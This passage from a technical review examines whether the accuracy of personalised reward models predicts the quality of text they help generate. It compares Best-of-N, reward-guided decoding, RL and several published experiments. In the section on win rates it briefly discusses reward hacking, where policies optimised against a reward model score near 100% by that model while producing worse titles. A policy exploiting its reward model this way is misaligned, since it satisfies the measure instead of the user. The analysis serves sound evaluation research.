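This fitted the experiments well, which used reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. Once the divergence K exceeds about log M, where M is the number of comparisons, further optimisation brings no benefit and may do harm. Because of the logarithm, doubling the divergence that the data can support requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 20 to 400.

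The result doesn't transfer directly to a user with 20 adaptation pairs, because a personalised reward model learns mostly from other people's preferences and only its personal part depends on those 20 pairs. But the personal part also makes this user's responses differ from everyone else's, so it is the part most likely to contain errors that optimisation can exploit.

### When no candidate suits the user

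In an accuracy test, one response in every pair is a response that the user preferred. During generation, the policy has to produce such a response itself. If it writes a response that suits the user with probability p, the chance that N candidates include at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each candidate independently has a 1% chance of being good, the chance that at least one is good is 15% with 16 candidates and 47% with 64. When none is good, even a perfect reward model can only select the least bad response.

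Tests of selection can also hide this problem. Frick and colleagues tested reward models on sets of 32 responses to questions with checkable answers. They dropped every question whose 32 responses were all wrong, since no reward model could have selected a correct one. This is reasonable for comparing reward models, but the remaining questions can't be used to estimate how often selection can help.

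Reward-guided decoding has a similar limit at each step, because it can choose only from the policy's most likely tokens, however high the reward for another token would be. Reinforcement learning is less restricted, since it can gradually make a rare response more common, but the policy has to produce that response sometimes for training to reinforce it.

### When accuracy would be enough

Accuracy would be enough for Best-of-N if the reward model correctly ordered every response the policy could produce to its users' prompts. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model always selects the best of the available candidates. No published test comes close to establishing that a reward model is this accurate. Perfect accuracy on 20 test pairs covers only 20 comparisons between other models' responses, and even an enormous test set might miss a rare response that the reward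 model overrates and that Best-of-N will select whenever it appears.

For reinforcement learning, a correct order is not enough, as the gold model with squeezed scores shows. Even correct scores don't guarantee that the policy will usually write the better response. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) points out that a policy trained with a penalty for leaving the original inherits the original's biases. The ideal result of such training is

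π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)

where π_ref is the original policy and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose one response has a reward of 2 and another has 1, β is 1, and the original policy is ten times as likely to write the second. After training, the policy is still 3.7 times as likely to write the second, although the reward is exactly right and training has worked perfectly. Reward-guided decoding also combines the reward with the original probabilities, so it can keep the same bias, and it needs correct scores for unfinished text as well.

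### Good responses without an accurate ranker

A policy can also write well for a user without a model that ranks responses accurately. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that a good policy often doesn't require a perfectly accurate reward model. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, reward models with accuracies between 59% and 76% improved the policy faster than the perfectly accurate one with squeezed scores. In the first few passes through the data, training on a less accurate reward model could even beat training on the gold score itself, though the gains levelled off sooner and could later reverse.

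In-context learning needs no reward model. If the prompt contains several of a user's past choices, all brief and informal, the policy can imitate that style without comparing any responses. In Rezk and colleagues' experiments with policies of at least 3 billion parameters, this approach produced text closer to the users' own than any reward-guided method did.

Some users may be hard to predict on test pairs but easy to write for. Suppose a user wants one-line answers, but both responses in every test pair run to several paragraphs. The user's choices will be close to random, so no reward model will score much above 50%. A policy that keeps its answers to one line would still please them.

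## Experiments with reward-guided decoding

In December 2025, Rezk and colleagues followed about ten reward models, most of them personalised, from the accuracy test to the text they helped to produce. They measured each method at three stages:

1. Reward-model accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the reward model scores the user's chosen response higher.
2. Policy accuracy is the share in which the score used during generation does so.
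3. Generation quality is the similarity of newly generated text to what the user wrote.

If accuracy is a good guide to personalisation, methods that do well at the first stage should do well at the other two.

Rezk and colleagues generated text with ARGS, a form of reward-guided decoding (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024). λ is again the weight on the reward, and setting it to zero gives ordinary decoding. Rezk and colleagues consider ARGS the only practical option for large numbers of users, because reinforcement learning for each user requires too many resources and Best-of-N is too slow.

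### How policy accuracy works

Policy accuracy replaces the reward r in the ordinary accuracy formula with s, which adds up the ARGS score over every token of a response:

s(x, y) = Σₜ [log π(yₜ | x, y_<t) + λ · r(x, y_≤t; z_u)]

Here y_<t is the response before token t, and y_≤t is the response up to and including token t. The formula scores the two responses already in the pair, without generating new text. For comparison, Rezk and colleagues also calculate how often the policy alone gives the chosen response a higher average log-probability per token than the rejected one.

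The guided score is a sum, while the unguided score is an average. A plain sum favours short responses, and this alone can make a guided policy score below the unguided one.

A less obvious problem is that Bradley–Terry rewards are determined only up to an additive constant. Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change reward-model accuracy or the generated text, because every candidate token at a given step gains equally. But it can change policy accuracy. Suppose the chosen response has 10 tokens and a total score of −20, and the rejected one has 15 tokens and a total of −22. If λ is 1 and every reward rises by 1, the totals become −10 and −7, so the rejected response scores higher. Two reward models that lead to exactly the same text can therefore have different policy accuracies.

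### From reward-model accuracy to policy accuracy

On TL;DR, the dataset of judgements on summaries, the reward models had 135 million parameters and guided policies of 135 million to 1.7 billion. These are the results for the largest policy:

| Method | Reward-model accuracy | Policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LoRe | 82.6% | 81.0% |
| MPU-Avg | 77.8% | 52.9% |
| MPU | 76.8% | 55.1% |
| Global reward model | 73.7% | 60.3% |
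| VPL | 68.7% | 60.7% |
| PReF | 65.3% | 49.7% |
| GenARM | 53.7% | 62.6% |
| Global reward model, averaged over tokens | 38.7% | 62.5% |
| No reward model | – | 64.6% |

MPU and MPU-Avg are simple baselines that give each user a separate small network. PAL had the most accurate reward model, at 87.0%, but its policy accuracy could not be measured because it doesn't support guided decoding.

Rezk and colleagues summarise the relationship with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of methods where the two measures agree on which method is better, minus the share where they disagree. τ is 1 if the measures always agree and 0 if they agree half the time. The eight reward models in the table form 28 pairs. The measures agree on 12 and disagree on 16, so τ is −0.14. Rezk and colleagues report 0.09 for this policy, probably because they calculated τ over individual training runs instead of averages.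 Their values for the three policies range from 0.08 to 0.31. Even at 0.31, the more accurate reward model has the higher policy accuracy in only about 65% of pairs.

LoRe did well on both measures. Its policy accuracy was 16 to 20 points higher than the unguided policy's, which Rezk and colleagues take as evidence that their measure can detect a method that works. LoRe also accounts for most of the agreement in the table. Of the other 21 comparisons, 5 agree and 16 disagree.

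LoRe's policy accuracy was also almost the same for all three policies, between 81.0% and 81.1%, so the reward probably outweighed the policy's own probabilities. If these users follow a rule about length, as the size of the dataset suggests, high policy accuracy is unusually easy to achieve for them. A reward that is positive at every token for users who like long summaries, and negative for those who like short ones, would rank most pairs correctly when simply summed over each summary's tokens.

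GenARM and the token-averaged global model seem to be at the other extreme. One had a reward-model accuracy of 54% and the other 39%, yet their policy accuracies were within 0.3 points of each other for every policy. Rezk and colleagues chose λ separately for each trained reward model to maximise policy accuracy on the training users. For a reward model that predicts almost nothing, the best λ may be close to zero, and the score would then depend almost entirely on the policy's own probabilities.

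The undetermined constant may also weaken the correlation. Across training runs, MPU's reward model accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points, but its policy accuracy with the largest policy had a standard deviation of 8 points. Arbitrary differences in the level of the rewards would cause this, but other differences between the runs could too.

On PRISM, the reward models had 500 million parameters and the policies had 500 million to 7 billion. τ ranged from 0.17 to 0.29. VPL had the highest policy accuracy, at 63.8% to 66.4%, although its reward model was 9.5 points less accurate than the global one. Rezk and colleagues call this a complete inversion of the ranking. But both accuracies come from the subset of 139 pairs, where each score has a margin of error of about 8 points.

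The comparison also covers only eight methods, so τ has to be beyond about ±0.64 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The published values are too low to justify choosing a reward model by its accuracy, but a larger comparison could still reveal a moderate relationship. With larger policies, the correlation weakened on TL;DR and strengthened on PRISM, and Rezk and colleagues don't know whether the data or the models caused the difference.

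### How Pref-LaMP works

TL;DR and PRISM record what people chose, but not what they would have written. For the third stage, Rezk and colleagues use Pref-LaMP, which they built from LaMP-5, a collection of researchers' abstracts and titles. In each pair, the preferred title is the author's own, and the rejected title comes from a similar abstract by another author. They pick that abstract at random from the closest matches found by an embedding model. The dataset has 485 authors for training and 126 new authors for testing, with about 49 pairs each.

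Suppose an abstract describes a way to detect sarcasm in tweets. The rejected title might come from someone else's paper on irony in product reviews. Both titles are human-written, because simple classifiers could detect the machine-written titles in the first version of the dataset.

The global reward model's 85.0% accuracy suggests that a reward model can get most pairs right just by picking the title that fits the abstract. The author also never chose between the two titles, so the pairs don't record anyone's taste in titles.

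Pref-LaMP's main advantage is in testing generation. The policy reads an abstract by one of the new authors and writes a title, which Rezk and colleagues compare with the real one. Their main measure is ROUGE-1, which counts shared words. If a generated title of eight words shares four with a real title of ten, 50% of the generated words are in the real title and 40% of the real words are in the generated one. The harmonic mean of the two gives a ROUGE-1 of 44. They also report BERTScore, which compares meaning.

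### From accuracy to generated titles

With the 7-billion-parameter policy, large differences in accuracy made almost no difference to the titles:

| Method | Reward-model accuracy | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved examples in the prompt | – | 48.9 |
| Global reward model | 85.0% | 46.0 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 46.0 |
| No personalisation | – | 45.5 |
| LoRe-Alt | 85.0% | 41.1 (varies widely between runs) |

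MPU-Avg, with an accuracy of 67.3%, also scored about 46. When two titles have ten words each, one more shared word adds 10 points, so the half-point gain from the global reward model or LoRe amounts to one extra matching word in every 20 titles.

LoRe-Alt, which trains LoRe's shared and personal parts in alternation, is the clearest case against relying on accuracy. It was as accurate as the global reward model, but its titles were on average nearly 5 points further from the authors' own. Across training runs, its accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.5 points while the quality of its titles varied widely, so one could not have predicted from accuracy which runs would produce bad titles.

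Across all the methods, the values of τ between each measure and ROUGE-1 were close to zero or slightly negative:

| Policy size | Reward-model accuracy | Policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | −0.13 | −0.02 |
| 1.5 billion | −0.13 | −0.05 |
| 3 billion | −0.15 | −0.16 |
| 7 billion | −0.11 | −0.11 |

Rezk and colleagues conclude that no existing measure predicts generation quality, and describe ranking and generation as completely decoupled. Calculating τ from nine methods' averages for the largest policy gives about +0.03 instead of −0.11. Even the sign therefore depends on the method of calculation, so the negative values don't show that accuracy does harm. When several methods produce equally good titles, their order is mostly noise, and no measure could predict it. The results are good evidence that a 20-point lead in accuracy on these pairs can fail to improve the text this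 system generates, but weak evidence about settings in which the choice of reward model changes the text more.

Rezk and colleagues suggest why high policy accuracy might not lead to better text. Policy accuracy compares scores summed over whole responses, so one bad token hardly affects it, but during generation one bad token can change the rest of the response. The policy also chooses among many tokens that appear in neither response of the test pair. A reward model could give every word of the real title a higher reward than the matching word of the rejected one, and still give its highest reward to an unsuitable third word.

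### Examples in the prompt

With policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reward guidance improved slightly on no personalisation. With the two larger policies, including examples of the author's earlier work in the prompt worked best. Examples relevant to the new abstract worked better than random ones, and more examples helped. With five examples, the 7-billion-parameter policy scored about 49, roughly 3 points above the best reward models, or about one extra matching word in every three titles. Its BERTScore was also higher, at 72.2 against 70.5 to 70.8 for the best reward-guided methods.

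Rezk and colleagues therefore recommend retrieved examples for policies of at least 3 billion parameters. This advice is well supported for drafting titles, but it is less clear that the policy has learned the author's style. Researchers often return to the same subject, so an earlier title on a similar topic may contain the terms the new one needs. Retrieving another author's titles on the same topic would show how much of the gain is personal, but the comparison doesn't include this test. A developer can also combine the two approaches by putting examples in the prompt and guiding decoding with a reward model.

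### Win rates from the guiding reward model

Rezk and colleagues also asked each reward model to compare the titles it had guided with unguided ones. The win rate is the share of cases in which it scored its own guided title higher:

| Method | Win rate, lowest to highest across the four policies |
|---|---|
| GenARM | 99.8–100% |
| Global reward model | 99.9% |
| LoRe-Alt | 96.0–97.0% |
| LoRe | 72.9–73.8% |
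| MPU | 61.5–61.9% |
| PReF | 54.8–56.1% |
| VPL | 48.4–51.1% |

GenARM improved nearly every title by this measure, but its titles scored slightly lower than the unguided ones on ROUGE-1. LoRe-Alt's win rate with the 7-billion-parameter policy was 96.3%, although its titles were the worst in the comparison above.

The measure is circular, because each reward model scores titles that it helped to choose. A win rate of 100% shows that the search for high-reward titles succeeded, and a rate near 50%, like VPL's, suggests that it failed. Neither rate shows whether the author would prefer the title. Rezk and colleagues call the high win rates reward hacking. The term fits LoRe-Alt better than the global reward model, because LoRe-Alt's titles got worse while the global model's stayed about the same.

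Khanov and colleagues used a similar measure when they introduced ARGS. The average reward of their responses rose by 19.6%, according to the reward model that had guided them. GPT-4 also judged the guided responses better than or equal to unguided ones in 64.3% of cases. This second check is not circular, though counting ties makes the figure higher than a plain win rate. The result suggests that guided decoding can improve text in some settings. Khanov and colleagues' reward model scored general helpfulness and harmlessness, which unguided responses often lacked. It was as large as the 7-billion-parameter policy it guided, whereas Rezk and colleagues used a reward model one-fourteenth the size of their largest policy.

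### Whether the reward had much influence

The ROUGE-1 scores may be nearly identical because the reward had little influence on the titles. This is an inference, since Rezk and colleagues don't report how much the guided titles differ from the unguided ones, but several facts support it.

For Pref-LaMP, they chose each reward model's weight λ by combining ROUGE-1, fluency and policy accuracy. A weight that damaged the titles would have scored badly, so a poor reward model would tend to get a small weight and produce titles close to the unguided ones. This is sensible for a developer, but it hides differences between reward models. Reporting the results at several fixed values of λ would show how much each reward model can damage the titles.

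A reward also has few chances to change a generated title. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* guided a 7-billion-parameter policy on the same kind of title task, using a small ranking model that steers the policy only when the policy is uncertain about the next token. Similarity to the authors' titles, measured by a related score, ROUGE-L, was 0.3819 at steering strengths of 1, 2, 5 and 10. On headlines, titles and tweets, the policy's average uncertainty was about that of a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 95% and 5%, or at most 85% and 15%. A reward needs a large weight to change choices like these. However, the method is not ARGS, and it is less sensitive to the steering strength because it leaves confident steps alone.

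The win rates limit this explanation. Two identical titles would receive the same score, and a tie isn't a win. The global reward model's 99.9% win rate therefore implies that guidance changed nearly every title, unless the unguided titles came from different decoding settings. The changes must have been small or replaced words without bringing the title closer to the author's.

The training pairs could explain this. A reward model trained on Pref-LaMP mainly learns to distinguish titles that fit the abstract from titles of other papers. But a 7-billion-parameter policy that has just read the abstract will rarely write a title for another paper. Its likely titles all fit, so this ability is of little use in choosing among them. This explanation is also an inference. If it is right, reward models with 85% and 66% accuracy lead to similar titles because the extra 19 points come from a distinction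 that is rarely needed during generation.

An experiment on the same collection of titles supports this. *Test-Time Personalization* (Zhang and He, 2026) trained reward models on a policy's own candidate titles, each labelled with its ROUGE similarity to the author's real title, then used them to select among up to 30 new candidates. A global reward model did no better than picking at random. Separate models for each author tracked the similarity more closely, with an average correlation of 0.37 against the global model's 0.24. When these models also learned the uncertainty of each label, they recovered at least half of the possible gain on each of five writing tasks, including titles. So a reward model trained on the kind of text it must judge can help a policy write titles closer to an author's own. But Zhang and He trained and tested with the same kind of measure, on the 30 authors with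 the most past work, and selected among finished titles instead of guiding each token.

### Reward models that score single tokens

Another objection is that most of these reward models were trained on complete responses, while ARGS uses them to score unfinished ones. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) trained a reward model on partial responses instead and got better results than ARGS with a standard reward model. If this mismatch caused the failure on Pref-LaMP, the remedy would be to use reward models trained on partial responses, and accuracy might still be useful for choosing among them.

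Rezk and colleagues' reply is that they tested such a model. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, build the reward from a second language model, π_r, and define the reward of a response as the sum of its log-probabilities:

r(x, y) = Σₜ log π_r(yₜ | x, y_<t)

They train it on ordinary pairs with a Bradley–Terry loss, so that the chosen response gets the higher sum. Because the sum has one term for each token, the model provides a reward for every possible next token without having to judge a fragment as if it were complete. The system then picks the next token with probability proportional to

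π(yₜ | x, y_<t) × π_r(yₜ | x, y_<t)^(1/β)

where a smaller β gives the reward more weight. When Xu and colleagues trained a GenARM model on judgements about harmlessness, it gave high rewards to words such as "respect" and "kind" and low ones to "ignore" and "cruel".

The GenARM paper also proves that a reward written as a log-probability can represent the same preferences as any other reward. Subtracting a constant for each prompt turns any reward into a log-probability and leaves the preferences between responses unchanged. The proof doesn't show that the model will learn those preferences from a limited number of pairs. In the paper's experiments, GenARM clearly outperformed earlier methods of guided decoding and matched DPO, and a GenARM model with 7 billion parameters could guide a policy with 70 billion.

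On Pref-LaMP, GenARM's accuracy was 83.9%, close to the global reward model's, and the titles it guided were no better than unguided ones. Rezk and colleagues conclude that designing a reward model for token-level guidance does not help. Their result suggests that scoring fragments was not the only problem, since GenARM avoids it and still did not improve the titles.

But the test covers only one version of GenARM. It was not personalised, so it could have improved the titles only by learning what authors in general prefer. It had 500 million parameters, compared with 7 billion in Xu and colleagues' experiment with a large policy. It also learned from the same pairs as the other reward models, in which the rejected title belongs to another paper. A fairer test of the objection would be to train a personalised GenARM model on pairs of titles that both fit the abstract, and then compare versions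 with different accuracies.

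## Experiments with Best-of-N sampling and other ways of using a preference model

Rezk and colleagues found no link between accuracy and the quality of generated titles, but they used only one generation method, reward-guided decoding. Other researchers have used preference models to choose among finished responses or to train the policy, and several report that better preference models lead to better text. The cleanest way to test this claim is to change the preference model and keep the policy, generation method, prompts and judge the same, but few published experiments do all of that.

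### Ranking six reward models twice

*Personalized RewardBench* claims most directly that a reward model's accuracy on the benchmark's preference pairs predicts how well it will guide a policy. The paper ranks six public reward models by accuracy, then uses each one for Best-of-16 and for PPO with the same small policy, Qwen2.5 0.5B, so that accuracy varies while the generation method stays fixed. A larger model, Qwen2.5 32B, scores the responses against the user's rubric.

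These are the averages over the benchmark's three subjects, with each model's rank in brackets:

| Reward model | Accuracy | Best-of-16 score | PPO score |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% (1) | 0.226 (1) | 0.333 (1) |
| Skywork 8B | 68.5% (2) | 0.187 (5) | 0.142 (4) |
| Skywork 1B | 66.9% (3) | 0.190 (3) | 0.165 (3) |
| Skywork 3B | 66.8% (4) | 0.190 (4) | 0.093 (5) |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% (5) | 0.179 (6) | 0.077 (6) |
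| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% (6) | 0.219 (2) | 0.329 (2) |
| No reward model | – | 0.136 | 0.136 |

The paper measures the agreement between two rankings with Spearman's ρ, which is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one reverses the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

For Best-of-16, the squared rank differences add up to 26, so Spearman's ρ is 1 − 156/210, or 0.26. For PPO, they add up to 22, and ρ is 0.37. Both match the published values. Accuracy on the older PRISM and Chatbot Arena subsets gave values between 0.03 and 0.14.

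InternLM2 1.8B accounts for most of the disagreement. It was the least accurate model by 11 points but came second in both generation tests. On arts and entertainment, its accuracy was 48.5%, slightly worse than guessing, yet the responses it picked there scored higher than any other model's. Without this model, ρ would be 0.70 for Best-of-16 and 0.90 for PPO. There is no good reason to leave it out, but a result that depends so heavily on one model is fragile. The correlation for Best-of-16 also changes with the subject, from −0.49 on arts and entertainment to 0.14 on lifestyle and 0.26 on society and culture.

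With six models, ρ must be roughly 0.886 or more to be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test, and only 12 of the 720 possible orders reach that value. If accuracy and generation were unrelated, ρ would still reach 0.26 about a third of the time and 0.37 a quarter of the time. The advantage over the older subsets is just as uncertain, and it may also come partly from the choice of questions, because the generation test used the new benchmark's own questions and rubrics.

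### What the narrow intervals and NDCG show

*Personalized RewardBench* acknowledges that six models is a small number, but argues that the rankings are robust because each accuracy comes from about a thousand pairs per subject. The 95% intervals are about ±3 points, but they only describe how precisely the test measured each model's accuracy. The uncertainty in ρ comes mainly from having six models, and more pairs per model would not reduce it.

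The intervals also leave the order of the models uncertain. Skywork 1B leads Skywork 3B by 0.1 points when the three subjects are weighted equally, but Skywork 3B leads by one pair, 1,906 correct to 1,905, when all 2,830 pairs are pooled. This change in order alone lowers ρ to 0.20 for Best-of-16 and 0.26 for PPO.

The paper also reports a much more impressive figure, a normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) of 0.92 for Best-of-16 and 0.93 for PPO. NDCG comes from research on search engines, where the first few results matter most. Here, the model that did best in generation gets 63 points, and the next five get 31, 15, 7, 3 and 1. The formula divides each model's points by log₂(1 + its position in the accuracy ranking), adds up the results, and divides that sum by the sum for a perfect ranking.

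InternLM2 7B came first in accuracy and in both generation tests. If the best model is ranked first, NDCG can't fall below 0.898, however badly the other five are ordered. A random order scores 0.70 on average, so the older subsets, with values from 0.66 to 0.70, did no better than chance. The new benchmark's high NDCG mostly reflects one correct choice, which a random guess would get right one time in six. A developer needs to pick the best model, but one success with six candidates is little evidence that accuracy will identify the best model again.

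The developers also ran PPO without a penalty for moving away from the original policy, and some of the runs seem to have collapsed. With Skywork 8B, the policy scored 0.361 on lifestyle questions but 0.043 on arts and 0.022 on society, far below the untrained policy's 0.123 and 0.138. A model's rank may therefore depend partly on which runs failed, and could change if the runs were repeated.

None of the six reward models had any information about the user, so the experiment tests whether a general reward model's accuracy on these pairs predicts its usefulness, not whether knowledge of an individual user improves generation.

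### A better preference model with a different decoder

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Drift*, fitted preference models to individual users and got clearly better text. Their method describes a user's taste as a weighted mixture of attributes such as "concise", "emotional" and "technical". To measure an attribute, a small language model calculates the probability of a response twice, once with an ordinary instruction (s₀) and once with an instruction to be, for example, emotional (sᵢ). The attribute's reward is the difference:

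rᵢ(x, y) = log π(y | x, sᵢ) − log π(y | x, s₀)

A response counts as emotional if the instruction to be emotional makes it more probable. This method doesn't require training a separate model for each attribute.

Drift then calculates the weights from the user's choices. For each attribute, it subtracts the reward of the rejected response from that of the chosen one, averages the differences over all the user's pairs, and scales the results so that the squares of the weights add up to 1. With only two attributes, average differences of 1.2 for "concise" and −0.5 for "emotional" would give weights of 0.92 and −0.38. A new choice only changes the averages, so updating the model takes almost no computation. Kim and colleagues start with about 40 attributes and keep the seven with the largest weights, positive or negative, for generation.

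The Drift paper tests accuracy on Perspective, its dataset of simulated personas, and on six PRISM participants with more than 50 pairs each. On Perspective, ordinary reward models with 1 or 2 billion parameters scored below 60% when they had fewer than 500 of a persona's choices. Drift did better with 50 choices than these models did with 500. On PRISM, the ordinary models were close to chance, while Drift stayed well above it with 40 pairs. The PRISM result is much less certain because it comes from only six participants, with few test pairs for each.

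For generation, Drift adds the weighted attributes to the policy's scores for every possible next token:

new score = h_policy + (1/β) Σᵢ pᵢ(hᵢ − h₀)

Here h stands for a model's scores before it converts them to probabilities, pᵢ is the weight of attribute i, and a smaller β gives the user's preferences more influence. Kim and colleagues gave each method 100 choices per persona and compared its text with the unguided policy's. They used two policies and two judges, a reward model trained on all of the persona's data and a GPT-based judge:

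| Method | Win rate over unguided text, lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| PPO | 45–48% |
| ARGS | 50–51% |
| DPO | 51–53% |
| Best-of-10 | 52–54% |
| DPA, a training method using five fixed attributes | 55–56% |
| Drift | 61–63% |

Drift had a more accurate preference model than the ordinary reward models behind PPO, ARGS and Best-of-10, but it also used a different decoder. Its attribute instructions directly change how likely the small model is to write each next word, whereas ARGS uses its reward model to score unfinished responses. Drift's gain could come from the more accurate preference model, the decoder, or both.

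Two tests that the main comparison does not include would help to separate these explanations. The first would use Drift's preference model to pick among the same ten candidates as the ordinary reward model, which would test the preference model's accuracy without Drift's decoder. The second would run Drift's decoder with weights fitted to another persona, which would show how much of the gain depends on fitting the weights to the right user.

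The win rates also depend on simulated preferences, since GPT-4 made the personas' choices. Kim and colleagues used personas because they considered it practically impossible to bring real annotators back to judge new text. They offer only case studies for PRISM.

### Changing only the preference model

*FaST* (Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2025) contains the best-controlled comparison. It introduces two small datasets in which every user answers the same questionnaire. DnD has 129 situations from a fantasy role-playing game, each with three possible actions. Its users are ten characters. ELIP has 100 general questions, each with four possible answers. Its eight users cover every combination of three preferences: simple or expert language, short or detailed answers, and a humorous or impersonal tone. GPT-4o wrote the options and made each user's choices.

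The preference model in FaST, called FaRM, also scores a response by its features. GPT-4o reads the questionnaire, without the users' choices, and proposes 20 features, such as caution or humour. A small language model rates every response on each feature from 1 to 5, and training finds the weights that make the user's choices most probable. When there are more than two options, the probability that the user picks option k is

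e^(score of k) / (sum of e^(score) over all the options)

which is the Bradley–Terry model when there are only two.

The comparison model was an ordinary reward model fine-tuned separately for each user on the same 50 or 64 answers. In DnD, FaRM picked the right one of three actions 69.4% of the time, and the ordinary model did so 62.6% of the time. In ELIP, which had four answers to choose from, the figures were 75.3% and 70.9%. These percentages are not comparable with pairwise accuracies, because guessing would give 33% in DnD and 25% in ELIP rather than 50%.

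Thonet and colleagues then used both models to guide the same 3-billion-parameter policy in three ways. One was Best-of-10. The others were Online-DPO, which repeatedly samples two responses and trains the policy to prefer the higher-scoring one, and rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), which repeatedly samples ten and trains the policy on the best. Within each method, the settings were the same for both preference models. GPT-4o-mini, which could see the user's profile, rated how well each response suited the user on a scale from 0 to 5:

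| Dataset and method | Gain in score with ordinary reward model | Gain in score with FaRM | FaRM's win rate against the ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DnD, Best-of-10 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 58.5% |
| DnD, Online-DPO | 0.35 | 0.48 | 67.6% |
| DnD, RFT | 0.37 | 0.46 | 60.0% |
| ELIP, Best-of-10 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 54.5% |
| ELIP, Online-DPO | 0.33 | 0.42 | 56.3% |
| ELIP, RFT | 0.49 | 0.57 | 48.3% |

The gains are measured against the policy without personalisation. The more accurate model led to higher scores in all six comparisons, and again in all six when Thonet and colleagues repeated them with a 1-billion-parameter policy. FaRM won five of the six direct comparisons, but its three margins on ELIP were small.

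This is evidence that a better preference model can lead to better text, but it comes from only two preference models, which differ in more than accuracy. FaRM's features are broad qualities such as humour, which apply just as well to the policy's new responses as to the questionnaire's options. The ordinary model got nearly 100% of its training choices right, which suggests it had memorised details of particular answers. FaRM may therefore have lost less accuracy than the ordinary model when applied to the policy's own text instead of the test options.

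The generation method also mattered more than the preference model. On ELIP, switching from the ordinary model to FaRM added 0.07 to 0.09 points, while switching from Best-of-10 to RFT added almost 0.4. The less accurate model with RFT easily beat the more accurate one with Best-of-10. DPO, which used neither preference model, gained 0.54. A developer comparing systems that use different generation methods would learn little from comparing the accuracy of their preference models.

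Learned preferences can be useful even when every option in the test is poor, as they were for Grog, a half-orc barbarian who likes direct and aggressive action. GPT-4o's options were often too careful for him, and the judge gave the actions chosen for him 2.87 out of 5, compared with an average of 3.46 for all ten characters. FaRM still learned positive weights for direct action and physical effort and a negative one for caution. After RFT, the policy's actions for Grog scored 3.30 and beat the originally chosen ones 71% of the time. An accuracy test on the questionnaire could not have measured that improvement, because none of its options suited Grog as well as the new actions did.

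Seo and Lee (2026), in *P-CHECK*, compare more preference models but control the selection step less tightly. Their system writes a checklist for each user and question, with items such as "compare the phones in short bullet points". It labels each item essential, important or optional, with a weight of 1, 0.7 or 0.3 respectively. A language model rates a response from 1 to 10 on every item, and the reward is the weighted sum of these ratings.

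To decide which checklist items matter during training, Seo and Lee also generate responses for users with very different tastes. They remove each item in turn and check whether those responses' total scores move closer to the chosen response's. If they do, the item was helping to distinguish this user's taste from other people's, so it gets more weight.

They trained the checklist writer on PRISM and tested it on BESPOKE, a dataset of users' histories with human-written reference answers. For generation, each reward model either picked from ten responses by Llama 3 8B or labelled pairs for DPO. BESPOKE's own metric scored the new responses for how well they met the user's needs and for depth, tone and style:

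| Reward model | Accuracy on BESPOKE | Best-of-10 score | DPO score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | 51.3% | 51.7 | 53.5 |
| VPL | 53.5% | 52.2 | 53.6 |
| Ryan and colleagues' persona method | 54.7% | 52.1 | 52.5 |
| Judge trained to write out its reasons | 61.4% | 54.9 | 56.6 |
| P-Check | 75.5% | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| No reward model | – | 51.6 | 51.6 |

Here, the models' ranking by preference accuracy closely matches their ranking by generation quality, with a Spearman's ρ of 0.90 for Best-of-10 and 0.70 for DPO. With five models, though, only a perfect match would be significant at the 5% level. The two most accurate models also did best in both tests, by margins too large to be an artifact of ranking. Best-of-10 gave the same order with GPT-4o-mini as the policy as it did with Llama.

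But the systems in the Best-of-10 comparison differed in more than accuracy. P-Check, PAL and VPL score each response separately. The other two systems were given all ten responses at once and picked the best, which is a different task from the two-way choice in the accuracy test. Part of P-Check's lead could therefore come from the difficulty of comparing ten long texts in one prompt. This problem affects the DPO result less, because every reward model labelled pairs, and P-Check's lead there was about as large.

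The accuracy and generation tests also appear to measure similar qualities. Seo and Lee formed the accuracy pairs by averaging BESPOKE's ratings of several aspects of personalisation, and the generation score is an average over four such aspects. A model that applies these criteria well would do well on both tests, so accuracy may be a better guide to generation scores on BESPOKE than elsewhere.

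Both papers describe models that would allow a cleaner test. Seo and Lee removed parts of their training method, which lowered accuracy on BESPOKE from 75.5% to 72.2% in one version and 66.7% in another. Thonet and colleagues built versions of FaRM with accuracies on DnD from 43% to 69%. Generating text with these versions would vary accuracy while keeping the kind of preference model and the selection step the same, but both papers report only the versions' accuracies.

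### Selecting responses without preference pairs

*Rethinking Personalized Generation* uses no pairwise judgements in its training data. It first measures how much perfect selection could improve a policy's output. The policy, Qwen2.5 7B, writes many candidates for each prompt, and the one closest to the user's own text is selected. With this ideal selection, the results kept improving as the number of candidates grew. When general reward models with about 8 billion parameters made the selection instead, the gains levelled off almost immediately. The policy was therefore already writing candidates much closer to the user's text than the ones these reward models could identify.

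The paper then trains a small ranking model, with 1 to 30 million parameters, to select among the candidates. Its inputs are the policy's internal representations of the prompt, the user's history and the candidate, rather than the text itself, and it predicts the candidate's ROUGE-L similarity to the user's own text. The training candidates come from the same policy, so they resemble the ones the model will rank.

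On nine datasets of short texts, long answers and recommendations with explanations, the ranker picked better candidates than any of the four general reward models. An 8-billion-parameter reward model retrained on the same candidates did better still, which suggests that the training data mattered more than the ranker's design. On the recommendation data, the ranker also matched personalised reward models trained on each user's labelled choices.

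The main experiment doesn't show that pairwise accuracy predicts generation quality, because it compares selectors without varying or measuring their accuracy on people's choices. The ranker uses no preference labels, but it learns from text that users wrote themselves, which is often more informative than a choice between two other texts. The ranker's training target is also the main measure of success. The paper adds BLEU, which the ranker was not trained on, but BLEU also counts shared wording, so it can't show whether users would prefer the selected text.

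### Why these results differ from the decoding results

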